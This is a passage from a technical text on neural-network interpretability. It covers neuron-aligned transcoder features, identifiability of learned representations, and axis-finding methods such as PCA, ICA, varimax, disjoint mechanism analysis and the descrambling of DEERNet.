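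Across 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, the features that matched individual neurons formed a distinct cluster. They were rare in early layers. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma model, they made up only 5.9 per cent of the dictionary but 57.9 per cent of all feature activations. They were also the most reproducible features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two 32,000-feature transcoders that differed only in random seed, about 9,800 features appeared in both, and 7,600 of those matched neurons. In dictionaries of a million features, the share of recurring features that matched neurons fell to just under half.

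Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on an automated interpretability test when the examples came from each neuron's strongest activations. When the examples came from the whole range of activations, the neurons scored noticeably worse. This may partly explain the disagreement with *Scaling Monosemanticity*, although the models and features also differed.

Neurons also did badly on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The selected transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in its strongest example for 75.6 per cent of the phrases, while the selected neuron did so for almost none. In a translation task, Gemma 3 4B had no dedicated neuron for "red" at the layer they examined. It activated three neurons that each had several meanings, and transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a cleaner "red".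 Shabalin and Piotrowski ran no systematic human evaluation, so all these readability scores come from automated measures.

The "red" example suggests interpreting neurons in groups. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) decomposes feed-forward activations into such groups and allows one neuron to contribute to several concepts. The groups did about as well as sparse autoencoders on interpretability benchmarks and worked better for steering the model's output.

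### A test with a random baseline

The rotation test carries over to any layer for which a decoder has labelled examples.

1. Record the activations just after the activation function. Fix the concepts, the data and the cut-off for a match before looking at any neuron.
2. Count the distinct concepts that the neurons match, once on their strongest activations and once over the whole range. In gated layers, score positive and negative activations separately, since Shabalin and Piotrowski found that they behave as different features.
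3. Draw ten or more random rotations. For each one, fill a square matrix with independent draws from a bell curve and make its columns orthogonal and of length 1. Apply it to the recorded activations before separating the signs, and count again with the same settings.
4. Apply a random permutation as a check on the code. The count must stay exactly the same.

The score has to depend on the labels. A score that rewards axes for being rarely active will usually fall under rotation, because mixing many sparse activations produces something close to a bell curve. That drop would show only that the basis is privileged, not that its axes match the labeled concepts.

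Suppose the neurons match 60 concepts and the ten rotations match between 10 and 14. The neuron axes are then clearly better than random ones. The decoder can read the neurons directly if these matches hold over the whole range of activations, but groups of neurons are a better unit if they hold only for the strongest activations. If the neurons match only 12 concepts, they are no better than random axes, and the decoder should search for better ones. Each layer needs its own test, because in Gemma 3 4B the share of transcoder activations from neuron-like features rose from near zero in early layers to over half by the middle of the model.

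## What training determines about a representation

An architecture's symmetries describe how one trained network could store its concepts differently without changing its outputs. Two separately trained networks could differ much more, since they might produce the same outputs from unrelated internal codes. Any axes a decoder found would then be an accident of one training run. For language models and most classifiers, the training task limits this difference at the last layer, where two networks with equal outputs usually have codes that are linear transformations of each other. Determining the axes themselves requires further assumptions.

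### Equal outputs and linear maps

The last step of a language model turns a vector f(x), computed from the text x, into a probability for each possible next token y:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

Here g(y) is the output vector that the model stores for token y, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Many image classifiers have the same form, with classes in place of tokens. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two such networks give the same probabilities, a single invertible matrix usually converts one network's representations into the other's.

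The proof compares two tokens, a and b. Dividing their probabilities cancels Z(x), and taking the logarithm leaves

log p(a|x) − log p(b|x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x)

A second network with the same probabilities has the same log-ratios, so its vectors f′ and g′ must satisfy

(g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x)

Suppose the representations have M coordinates. Choose M pairs of tokens, and make their difference vectors the columns of a matrix L for the first network and L′ for the second. The M equations combine into L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x). If L and L′ are invertible, then

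f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x) = Af(x)

The matrix A is the same for every input because x appears in neither L nor L′.

For example, suppose two networks each have two coordinates and three tokens, which give two independent difference vectors. These are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first network, and (1, 1) and (0, 2) in the second. An input with log-ratios 2 and 1 has the representation (2, 1) in the first network. In the second, the coordinates must satisfy f′₁ + f′₂ = 2 and 2f′₂ = 1, so the representation is (1.5, 0.5). The second network's first coordinate mixes both of the first network's coordinates, and the map between the two representations also changes lengths and angles.

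A final normalisation step limits what A can be. If both networks end in RMSNorm and the gains are folded into the output vectors, every f(x) has the same length, and A must preserve it. If the inputs are varied enough, A must therefore be a rotation. This fits McCann's report that separately trained transformers differ by a near-random rotation.

### When the outputs are not varied enough

The derivation needs M token pairs whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both networks, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This requires at least M + 1 possible outputs, so a classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional last layer can't meet it. Its outputs fix at most nine dimensions of the representation. A language model with tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions has enough outputs.

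Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild because randomly initialised vectors are linearly dependent with probability zero. In a trained network, however, the difference vectors may be nearly dependent. Such a network would still meet the condition, but a tiny difference in outputs could then accompany a large difference in representations.

When the condition fails, any component of f(x) at right angles to all the difference vectors has no effect on the probabilities. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) defines the effective part of a representation as what remains after removing such components. It proves that two networks give the same probabilities exactly when an invertible linear map connects their effective parts. The representations can have different numbers of coordinates, provided their effective parts have the same dimension. Outside the effective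 part, they can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

For example, a coordinate outside the effective part might store sentence length in one network and random noise in the other. A probe (a classifier trained on activations to predict a labelled concept) would find sentence length in the first network but not in the second, even though their outputs never differ. A decoder can avoid this problem by projecting last-layer activations onto the span of the difference vectors before looking for concepts.

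Networks with the same outputs must share some linear structure. For example, a model asked "Is the text written in English?" after a text s answers from its representation of the text and question together. If that representation is a linear function of f(s) plus a constant, at least in the directions that separate "yes" from "no", a linear probe can read the answer from f(s), without the question. Marconato and colleagues prove that this linear relationship holds either in all networks with the same output distribution or in none, as long as the directions involved lie in the effective part.

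Within the effective part, g("easy") − g("easiest") is parallel to g("lucky") − g("luckiest") exactly when the log-ratio of the first two words' probabilities is a fixed multiple of the log-ratio for the other two after every text. A decoder can therefore test whether such directions are parallel from the outputs alone.

### Networks that only nearly agree

Trained networks never match each other's outputs exactly. Marconato and colleagues point out that a network of fixed size may be unable to represent the true distribution of its data. The exponential also gives every token sequence a nonzero probability, while many sequences never occur in real text. They do not analyze the possibility that training stops at a poor solution.

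Roeder and colleagues tested how close the representations of trained networks come to being linearly related. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two representations correlate most strongly. An average correlation of 1 means that the representations are linear transformations of each other. In a simulation with 18 classes and two-dimensional representations, designed to meet the theorem's conditions, the correlation reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. For networks trained to match the top and bottom halves of photographs, the correlation rose with more training, more data and wider layers. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were more linearly related than three earlier layers, as expected from the theorem. Because these models differ in their predictions as well as their size, the comparison tests the trend and not the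 exact result.

Two networks can have nearly equal outputs but very different representations. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and one network gives the second token a probability of one in a million while the other gives it one in a billion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far one distribution is from another, is only about 0.000006 nats, but the log-ratio of the two tokens' probabilities differs by 6.9 between the networks. Log-ratios are linear in f(x), so if both networks have the same difference vector, of length 1, their representations differ by 6.9 along it. Training does little to reduce this difference because it barely changes the loss.

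Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, credit Nielsen and colleagues (2025) with showing that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' output distributions doesn't guarantee similar last-layer representations. Nielsen and colleagues also constructed a different distance between output distributions that, when small, does guarantee this similarity. Similar test losses are therefore weak evidence that two models have similar representations.

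### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Everything so far compares one network with another. These comparisons concern what Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability, which means that every optimal training run gives the same representation up to a simple transformation and an error of at most ε. Structural identifiability means that the representation from every such run matches the true factors behind the data, such as the position and colour of an object in a rendered image, again up to a simple transformation and a small error.

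Two training runs can agree perfectly and both be wrong. If each returns the axes "red plus round" and "red minus round", they agree, but neither has isolated a concept. However, runs that match the true concepts up to order and sign must also match each other up to order and sign, so poor agreement rules out reliable recovery of those concepts. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that structural identifiability can't be evaluated without the true concepts, but that it requires agreement between runs.

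Klindt and colleagues claim that a classifier's last-layer representation is a linear function of the true factors. They assume that such factors generated the data, that no two settings of the factors give the same representation, and that every factor matters to the task. They call the first assumption "somewhat controversial". The last is also strong, since a network trained only to tell bricks from balls need not represent colour.

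Nelson and colleagues extend the statistical result to earlier layers. Let f now be the part of the network up to the chosen layer, and g the function that computes the output from that layer. If a second run, with parts f′ and g′, has the same outputs, then g′(f′(x)) = g(f(x)), so f′(x) = g′⁻¹(g(f(x))). Suppose neither g nor g′ locally stretches or shrinks distances by more than a factor of 1 + L. For small L, the map g′⁻¹∘g then nearly preserves distances, so it is close to a rotation plus a shift. The error bound is proportional to √(2L + L²), which is 0.14 at L = 0.01 and 0.46 at L = 0.1. Many networks will be too far from preserving distances for this bound to be much use to a decoder.

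One test of the theory used pairs of autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it, trained on handwritten digits. The experiment varied how much the activation function could distort distances, and pairs with less distortion agreed more closely.

Nelson and colleagues also compared existing models with the same architecture and training data. For two runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the best linear map left an average error of 13 per cent of the representation's diameter. They call the linear alignment of such models excellent, but with an error of that size, individual concepts could still differ between models.

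| Transformation between two runs | Error, Pythia-160M | Error, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Best permutation | 0.219 | 0.382 |
| Independent component analysis | 0.202 | 0.312 |
| Best rigid fit | 0.150 | 0.206 |
| Best linear map | 0.131 | 0.175 |

Independent component analysis searches each representation separately for statistically independent axes, without using paired inputs from the two networks. It closed 25 per cent of the gap between the best permutation and the best rigid fit for Pythia, 40 per cent for the image classifier ResNet-18, and nearly 60 per cent for a masked autoencoder, a model trained to fill in hidden parts of its input. Unlabelled activations therefore contain some information about shared axes, but much of the mismatch remains.

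### Why independence is not enough

Disentanglement methods often assume that the true factors vary independently, so that an object's colour carries no information about its size. This assumption isn't enough to recover the factors if the function that turns them into data can take any form. Squires and Ravikumar trace this result to Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), and Locatello and colleagues (2019) made the same point about modern disentanglement methods.

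To see why, suppose hue and size are independent, and each object is described by its percentile on both. We can convert each percentile to the corresponding value on a standard bell curve, rotate the pair of values by 45 degrees, and convert the results back to percentiles. Because the two bell-curve values are independent, their joint distribution is circular, and rotation doesn't change it. The two new factors are therefore also independent and have the same distributions as the hue and size percentiles.

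An object at the 84th percentile for both hue and size is at the 50th and 92nd percentiles on the new factors, which mix hue and size. An object at the 84th percentile for hue and the 50th for size is at the 76th on both new factors. A generator that converts the new factors back to hue and size before drawing each object would produce exactly the same images, so no number of unlabelled images can distinguish the original pair from the mixtures. Recovering the original pair requires labels, data collected under different conditions, or limits on how the factors can produce the data.

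Squires and Ravikumar's framework gives a general way to work out how much ambiguity such assumptions leave. One set of assumptions covers how the concepts are distributed, and another covers how they produce activations. Each set allows certain ways of re-expressing the concepts, and the remaining ambiguity consists of the re-expressions that both sets allow.

For example, if activations are a linear function of the concepts, the second list contains every invertible linear map. If the concepts are also independent and each has a variance of 1, the only linear maps on both lists are rotations. Requiring that at most one concept follow a bell curve leaves only reorderings and sign flips. This result is the basis of independent component analysis. Squires and Ravikumar mention only reordering, but flipping a concept's sign also preserves all these assumptions. Sparsity can replace independence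 if the concept directions meet certain conditions, but the looser model behind common sparse autoencoders doesn't have the same guarantee.

The framework also covers concepts that produce activations with some randomness. Suppose a unit is on for half of all inputs, which two explanations fit equally well. In the first, two concepts are equally common, and one always turns the unit on while the other always leaves it off. In the second, one concept is present in three quarters of inputs and turns the unit on two thirds of the time, and the other is present in the remaining quarter and never turns it on. When the unit is off, the first explanation leaves only one possible concept, while under the second the two are equally likely. The theorem avoids such cases by restricting the randomness, for example to normally distributed noise with a known covariance.

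These guarantees assume unlimited data and a correct model of how the concepts produce the activations. Squires and Ravikumar leave open what happens when that model is wrong, as it usually is for someone decoding a real network.

### Limiting how factors produce data

Nelson and colleagues assume that the true factors are independent, that they aren't normally distributed, and that the data approximately preserve distances between factor values. The last condition is plausible for some images. If a white square moves across a black frame, each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. Under these assumptions, an autoencoder is guaranteed to recover the factors up to a rigid transformation and a small error if it reconstructs the data perfectly and its decoder also nearly preserves distances. Independent component analysis then reduces the ambiguity from the rigid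 transformation to the order and signs of the factors.

Nelson and colleagues tested this recipe on four image datasets with known factors. Modularity, the degree to which each recovered coordinate carries only one factor, rose from an average of 0.39 for plain autoencoders to 0.65 after independent component analysis. The best specialised method averaged 0.59. On MPI3D, which contains real photographs of a robot, a specialised method scored higher, 0.51 against 0.44. These scores show each method at its best because the protocol uses the true factors to choose training settings, and someone decoding an unknown network wouldn't have those factors.

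A second experiment used a masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. Nelson and colleagues trained decision trees to tell genetically altered cells from controls, and tested them on plates held out from training. Each split in a tree uses a single coordinate, so the trees benefit from axes that separate the biological effect from technical differences between plates. For all six genes, trees using the independent axes scored 0.023 to 0.043 higher than trees using a random rotation, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the choice of axes matters in a large model, but the experiment can't show that the method found the true factors in these images, because nobody knows what they are.

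### Recovering chosen concepts from filtered data

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Interpretable Concepts* that a few filtered datasets can be enough to recover the concepts of interest without recovering every factor behind the data. They start with an unfiltered dataset, such as images of many objects, and add datasets filtered by concept, such as images of dark red objects.

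In their model, each image x comes from a hidden vector z through a function that may be highly nonlinear, as long as it is differentiable and never maps two vectors to the same image. A concept is a linear function of z, such as redness r = a·z. The filter is imprecise. For a target redness b, it keeps an image with a probability proportional to

exp(−(r − b)² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how imprecise it is.

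Consider one filtered dataset with target 3 and another with target 1. For any image, the logarithm of the ratio of its densities in the two datasets is

[(r − 1)² − (r − 3)²] / 2σ² + constant = 2r/σ² + another constant

The r² terms cancel, and so does the image's density in the original dataset. A perfect classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart would therefore measure redness up to scale and offset, even if redness is a very complicated function of the pixels. Correlations in the original data, such as red objects often being fire engines, don't affect this result. The result would fail if the person filtering for redness also favoured well-lit photographs, because the ratio would then also depend on lighting.

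For n concepts, the proof also compares log-ratios and solves linear equations. It requires four conditions:

- The concept directions are linearly independent.
- The error in every filter follows a bell curve with the same σ.
- For any two concepts, some dataset filters on the first and not the second.
- The filters vary enough in their combinations of concepts and targets to make the equations solvable.

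To recover n concepts, n + 1 filtered datasets and one unfiltered dataset are typically enough, however many dimensions z has. Five concepts in a 1,000-dimensional z would therefore require seven datasets, while earlier methods that recover all of z need about 1,000.

The theorem determines each concept's value up to scale and offset, but not the concepts' order. It gives no information about properties that none of the filters use. It doesn't require knowing which concepts each filter uses, but this knowledge would determine the order because no two concepts appear in exactly the same datasets.

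Rajendran and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with two to four concepts in hidden spaces of three to eight dimensions. The average correlation between recovered and true values was between 0.86 and 0.98. They also used the theory to steer a LLaMA language model towards truthful answers, which raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 25.7 to 29.5 per cent. For the steering experiment, they assumed that the model already represents truthfulness linearly, so it doesn't test the recovery theorem.

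### Assumptions and remaining ambiguity

The first four rows concern agreement between networks, and the others concern recovery of the true factors or concepts.

| Starting point | Further assumptions | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, equal output probabilities | Diverse outputs, same number of coordinates | One invertible linear map |
| Last layer, equal output probabilities | None | A linear map on the effective part, and anything outside it |
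| Last layer, small Kullback–Leibler divergence | None | Possibly large differences, even after the best linear map |
| Earlier layer, equal outputs | The rest of the network nearly preserves distances | A rotation and a shift, plus an error |
| Independent factors | None | Nonlinear mixtures of the factors |
| Independent factors with unit variance | Linear mixing | A rotation |
| Independent factors with unit variance | Linear mixing, at most one factor on a bell curve | Order and sign |
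| Independent factors, none on a bell curve | Data and decoder nearly preserve distances, perfect reconstruction | Order and sign, plus an error |
| Datasets filtered by concept | The four conditions above | Order, scale and offset of each concept, and all other properties |

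## Finding axes from the activations alone

When a layer's concept axes are identifiable from its activations, a decoder can look for them by searching for the rotation with the best score. The score must depend only on unlabelled activations and be best when each axis carries a single concept. Common scores reward high variance, distance from a bell curve, sparsity or smoothness. They all assume that the layer has no more concepts than dimensions. Layers that store more concepts need sparse dictionaries instead.

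### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the coordinates along them are uncorrelated.

Suppose redness and roundness are uncorrelated in the two-neuron network, with variances of 4 and 1, and the code has been rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron then has a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is 1.5. PCA finds the direction of greatest variance, (0.71, 0.71), which has variance 4, and the direction at right angles to it, (−0.71, 0.71), which has variance 1. These are the directions for "red" and "round", so PCA has undone the rotation.

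This works only because the variances differ. If both were 1, the covariance matrix would be the identity I. Any rotation R would leave that matrix unchanged, since RIRᵀ = I, so every direction would have a variance of 1. PCA software would still return two axes, but chance differences in the sample would determine them.

Leemann and colleagues prove that PCA recovers uncorrelated concepts up to order and sign if their variances all differ and their directions are perpendicular. They think perpendicular directions are unlikely in practice. Suppose "red" has the direction (1, 0) and "round" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), about 53 degrees away, and both have variance 1. PCA returns the axes (0.89, 0.45), which lies halfway between them, and (−0.45, 0.89). The first axis measures the sum of redness and roundness, and the second measures their difference.

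### Whitening

Whitening transforms the activations so that their variance is 1 in every direction. One way to do this is to rotate the activations onto their principal axes and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. In the last example, the variances along the principal axes are 1.6 and 0.4, so the divisors are 1.26 and 0.63. The directions for "red" and "round" become (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), so they are now at right angles.

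The same thing happens whenever the concepts are uncorrelated. Let s be the vector of concept values, each scaled to a variance of 1, and let x = As be the whitened activations. Then

I = E[xxᵀ] = A E[ssᵀ] Aᵀ = AAᵀ

so A is a rotation. Whitening therefore replaces an unknown n × n matrix with an unknown rotation, which has n(n − 1)/2 angles instead of n² entries. In this sense, as Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) put it in *Independent Component Analysis*, whitening solves half of the problem.

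Variances and correlations can't solve the other half of the problem, which is finding the rotation. *FastICA with Learned Scores from the Empirical Characteristic Function* (2026) points out that if x is white, then Qx is also white for any rotation Q. Whitening removes the differences in variance that PCA relies on so that the concept directions are at right angles.

Whitening also enlarges directions that barely vary, which may contain mostly noise. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend discarding the directions with the smallest variances before whitening. Using the recovered directions in the original network, for example to add a concept to the activations, requires a decoder that maps them back with the inverse of the whitening matrix.

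### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses the remaining rotation so that the distributions along the axes are as far from a bell curve as possible. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to a bell curve than the variables themselves, so an axis that mixes concepts tends to look more like a bell curve than an axis with only one concept.

One measure of this distance is excess kurtosis. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1, it is

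kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3

Subtracting 3, the kurtosis of a bell curve, makes the result negative for flat distributions and positive for those with heavy tails. Hyvärinen and Oja use two properties of the version without rescaling to unit variance, E[y⁴] − 3(E[y²])². The kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their kurtoses, and multiplying a variable by c multiplies its kurtosis by c⁴.

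Take two independent concepts s₁ and s₂ that are uniformly distributed between −√3 and √3, which gives them a variance of 1. Their fourth moment is 9/5, so each has an excess kurtosis of 1.8 − 3 = −1.2. The coordinate along an axis at angle t from the first concept is

y = s₁ cos t + s₂ sin t

and its kurtosis is

kurt(y) = −1.2(cos⁴t + sin⁴t)

The table compares this with two Laplace distributions, which have a sharp peak and heavy tails, and with two bell curves.

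| Angle of the axis | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two uniform concepts | −1.2 | −1.05 | −0.75 | −0.6 | −0.75 | −1.2 |
| Two Laplace concepts | 3 | 2.63 | 1.88 | 1.5 | 1.88 | 3 |
| Two bell-curve concepts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the uniform concepts, kurtosis is furthest from 0 when the axis carries a single concept and closest to 0 at 45 degrees, where the two are equally mixed. The variance is 1 at every angle, so PCA can't distinguish these axes. Coordinates at 45 and 135 degrees are uncorrelated but not independent, because when the first reaches its maximum of 2.45, both concepts are at their maxima and the second must be 0.

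In a larger layer, the decoder starts with an arbitrary axis and turns it in the direction that moves its kurtosis away from 0 fastest, until no small turn helps. It then searches for the next axis only at right angles to those already found. Hyvärinen and Oja also give a more rigorous justification for this procedure. If coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, their total dependence equals a constant minus the sum of their distances from a bell curve, with both measured using entropy. Making the coordinates as unlike bell curves as possible therefore makes them as independent as possible.

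The order and signs of the concepts remain unknown. In the two-concept example, the score is equally good at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which correspond to s₁, s₂, −s₁ and −s₂. With n concepts there are 2n such directions, and the search's starting point determines which one it finds first. The original scale is also lost, because ICA sets every variance to 1. If a concept is absent from most inputs, its distribution has a long tail on one side, and a decoder can choose the sign that makes this tail positive. This convention gives the wrong sign for a concept that most inputs have.

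### Concepts that ICA cannot separate

ICA can recover one concept whose values follow a bell curve, because the other axes determine its axis. It can't separate two or more such concepts, because rotating them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, but it still returns axes for them. Random fluctuations in the sample determine those axes, as *How Many Separable Sources?* explains. The same can happen with concepts that differ only slightly from a bell curve, at the sample sizes typical of brain imaging or gene expression studies.

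Bell-curve noise does little harm if it fills only the dimensions without concepts. If 50 independent concepts occupy 50 of a layer's 1,000 dimensions and the other 950 contain such noise, the search can still find the 50 concept axes and should stop after finding them.

Some concepts escape the kurtosis score even though they are far from a bell curve. A concept that is present in a share p of inputs and absent from the rest has an excess kurtosis of

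1/(p(1 − p)) − 6

Kurtosis is −2 when half of the inputs have the concept, about 95 when 1 per cent do, and almost exactly 0 when 21 per cent do. A search based on kurtosis would therefore miss a concept that about a fifth of inputs have. One alternative that Hyvärinen and Oja describe also includes the third moment, which measures asymmetry and would detect this concept.

Kurtosis is also sensitive to outliers, so the search could pick an axis because of one unusual input. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend scores that grow more slowly, such as the average of log cosh y compared with its value for a bell curve.

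Even with a good score, the search can stop at an axis that scores better than its neighbours but isn't a true axis. In a later review, Hyvärinen (2013) complains that scientists often report independent components without any validation. He recommends repeating the analysis from many starting points and on resampled data, then matching the components across runs, since their order is random. To test significance, he checks whether components from separate sets of data agree more than they would if the rotation after whitening were completely random. A decoder can run the same test on two halves of the recorded activations, and shouldn't name components that appear in only one half.

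### Varimax

Henry Kaiser proposed varimax in 1958 to make the results of factor analysis easier to read. It looks for a rotation that gives each input a few large coordinates and many close to zero. If yᵢⱼ is the value of input i on axis j, varimax maximises the variance of the squared values on each axis, added over all axes:

Σⱼ [meanᵢ(yᵢⱼ⁴) − (meanᵢ(yᵢⱼ²))²]

In the two-neuron network, the brick is at (1, 0) and the tennis ball at (0, 1). The squared values on each axis are 1 and 0, which have a variance of 0.25, so the total score is 0.5. After a 45-degree rotation, every squared value is 0.5 and the score is 0.

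On whitened activations, the second term is the same for every rotation, so varimax maximises the total kurtosis. It therefore finds the same axes as ICA when the concepts have heavy tails. With two uniform concepts, however, it picks the worst rotation, the 45-degree mixtures, because the total kurtosis is −1.2 there and −2.4 on the true axes. Varimax suits concepts that are absent from most inputs, but not concepts such as size or brightness, whose values may be evenly spread.

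In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) apply varimax to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. They prove that varimax finds the concept axes, up to order and sign, if the concepts are independent and all have heavier tails than a bell curve. The method allows concepts to have different variances but, like PCA, has the weakness of assuming that their directions are at right angles.

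Zhao and colleagues first tested whether the representation had any preferred directions. They took the principal components of the image vectors, scaled them to equal variance, and gave each image its own random rotation. This preserves the length of every vector but destroys any directions that the images share. Applying the same rotation to every image would not work, because varimax would undo it. For photographs from the ImageNet dataset, both the average kurtosis and the best varimax score were clearly different from those for the randomly rotated vectors. For two kinds of random noise, neither measure differed significantly (the four p-values were between 0.55 and 0.81). The test needs no labels, so it is easy to run before a longer search. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that structured noise could also produce preferred directions.

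Zhao and colleagues reduced CLIP's 512 dimensions to 50 axes. One rotated axis grouped images of butterflies feeding on flowers, while an unrotated principal component mixed animals with furniture. They chose the butterfly axis by hand, though a second one, picked at random, also had a clear theme.

They also used the axes to remove misleading information. In the Waterbirds dataset, most birds appear against their usual background of land or water, and classifiers often rely on the background. Removing axes that matched descriptions of backgrounds raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 38.1 to 60.7 per cent. Keeping all 50 axes gave only 39.0 per cent, so the gain came from removing axes, not from reducing to 50 dimensions. The main comparison doesn't include a test of removing unrotated components, so it doesn't show how much varimax contributed.

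### Correlated concepts

Real concepts are often correlated. Leemann and colleagues give the example of jack-o'-lanterns, which mostly appear in photographs with dark backgrounds. A classifier had mistaken a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, and explaining that error requires a decoder that separates "dark" from "pumpkin".

Whitening makes this harder because it forces the recovered coordinates to be uncorrelated. If two concepts have a correlation of 0.5, we can draw them as arrows 60 degrees apart, since the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. Uncorrelated coordinates have to be 90 degrees apart, so even in the best pair, each coordinate is 15 degrees from its concept, though their correlation is still 0.97. If the concepts have a correlation of 0.9, the error grows to 32 degrees and each coordinate's correlation with its concept falls to 0.85.

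For moderate correlations this error is small, and Hyvärinen notes that ICA often works well even when the components are far from independent. The larger risk is that ICA returns a different rotation altogether, because the argument that it recovers the true axes no longer applies.

Leemann and colleagues tested how correlated factors affect ICA, using rendered images of simple objects with six known factors, such as wall colour and orientation. Their score, DCI, is 1 if each recovered coordinate predicts exactly one factor and each factor is predicted by exactly one coordinate. In one experiment, they trained a classifier with a six-dimensional representation. When the factors were independent, ICA scored 0.65, against 0.29 for the network's own axes. When floor and background colours were correlated, ICA scored between 0.31 and 0.41.

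They also trained four types of autoencoder designed to keep factors on separate axes, each with three different pairs of correlated factors. PCA made the axes worse in all twelve cases, and ICA improved them in only two.

Their alternative, disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA), relies on how images are formed. If one factor changes a bird's wings and another its beak, small changes in the two factors affect different pixels, however strongly the factors are correlated. DMA computes the gradient of each recovered coordinate with respect to the pixels, then searches for axes whose gradients don't overlap. Leemann and colleagues prove that this recovers the factors up to order and scale, provided the network responds only to changes that the factors can cause. DMA needs the network as well as its recorded activations, because the activations don't include gradients.

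A second version, independent mechanism analysis (IMA), allows the affected pixels to overlap but requires the gradients to be at right angles and their relative strengths to vary between images. Without this variation, "left half of the sky" and "right half of the sky" would fit no better than "upper half" and "lower half". In tests on images built to satisfy only one method's conditions, that method scored 1.00 and the other scored about 0.25.

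DMA gave the best axes in eleven of the twelve autoencoder cases. It also beat the other methods on the classifier with correlated factors, but it scored only 0.39 to 0.44, well below the 0.65 that ICA reached with independent factors. When factors are strongly correlated, these methods probably won't give clean axes for a classifier.

The theorems require the following conditions.

| Method | Conditions on the concepts | Conditions on how they are encoded |
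|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with different variances | Directions at right angles |
| ICA | Independent, at most one on a bell curve | Linearly independent directions |
| Varimax, as Zhao and colleagues use it | Independent, with heavy tails | Directions at right angles |
| DMA | None on their distribution | Each concept affects separate pixels, and the network ignores other changes |
| IMA | None on their distribution | Pixel effects at right angles with varying relative strengths, and the network ignores other changes |

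Leemann and colleagues also applied DMA to an image classifier trained on photographs of birds, for which no list of true factors exists. They extracted 30 axes from its 512 dimensions. One axis ranked the images from black birds to white ones, and this order matched human annotations of colour. This is encouraging, but a match with one annotation doesn't show that the axis is free of other concepts.

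### Descrambling a small network

Smoothness is a natural score when a network processes signals, because neighbouring points in a signal usually have similar values. Amey, Keeley and colleagues (2021) used it in *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups* to decode DEERNet, a network that helps chemists to measure distances within biomolecules. The chemists attach magnetic tags to a molecule and record a signal that oscillates more slowly the further apart the tags are. The frequency falls with the cube of the distance. A sample contains molecules with many different distances, so the recorded signal is

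Γ(t) = ∫ p(r)γ(r, t) dr

where p(r) describes how common each distance r is, and γ(r, t) is the signal from one such distance at time t. DEERNet estimates p from a noisy recording of Γ.

The simplest version has two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, with a sigmoid-shaped activation function between them. Its 256 inputs are ordered by time and its 256 outputs by distance. The hidden neurons have no such order, because training starts from random weights and doesn't favor any particular order. Amey and colleagues call such a representation "scrambled".

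To descramble it, they insert P⁻¹P, which equals the identity, after the first weight matrix:

y = F₂W₂F₁P⁻¹PW₁x

Here F₁ and F₂ are the activation functions. P⁻¹ cancels P before F₁ acts, so any invertible P leaves the output unchanged. PW₁ only describes the first layer in a different basis. This change of basis is not a symmetry of the network, because a rotation does not generally commute with a sigmoid.

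Next, they choose P to make the rotated signals smooth. Let X contain the training inputs as columns, so that S = W₁X contains the hidden layer's values before the activation function. If D is the matrix that computes second derivatives, the score to minimise is

‖DPS‖²

which is the sum of the squared entries of DPS. Each column of PS is treated as a curve across the hidden positions. For instance, the values 0, 3, 1, 2 have second differences of −5 and 3, which contribute 34 to the score, while the same values in the order 0, 1, 2, 3 contribute nothing. A single P has to smooth the curves for all inputs at once.

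Without a constraint, P = 0 would give a perfect score, so Amey and colleagues restrict P to rotations without reflections. They use the Cayley transform

P = (I − Q)(I + Q)⁻¹

where Q is antisymmetric, meaning that Qᵀ = −Q. The entries above the diagonal of Q can take any values, and P will still be a rotation, so an ordinary optimiser can adjust them freely. In two dimensions, Q has one free number q, and P rotates by an angle of 2 arctan q. Setting q = 0 gives no rotation and q = 0.41 gives 45 degrees.

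The raw matrix W₁ looked like noise, but PW₁ showed a pattern of interlocking waves. Amey and colleagues applied Fourier transforms to both sides of the matrix to see how it connected input frequencies to hidden frequencies. They concluded that the layer removes high-frequency noise, removes the constant baseline with a notch filter at zero frequency, and rescales the frequency axis by roughly a cube root. This rescaling would make sense for a signal whose frequency depends on the cube of distance.

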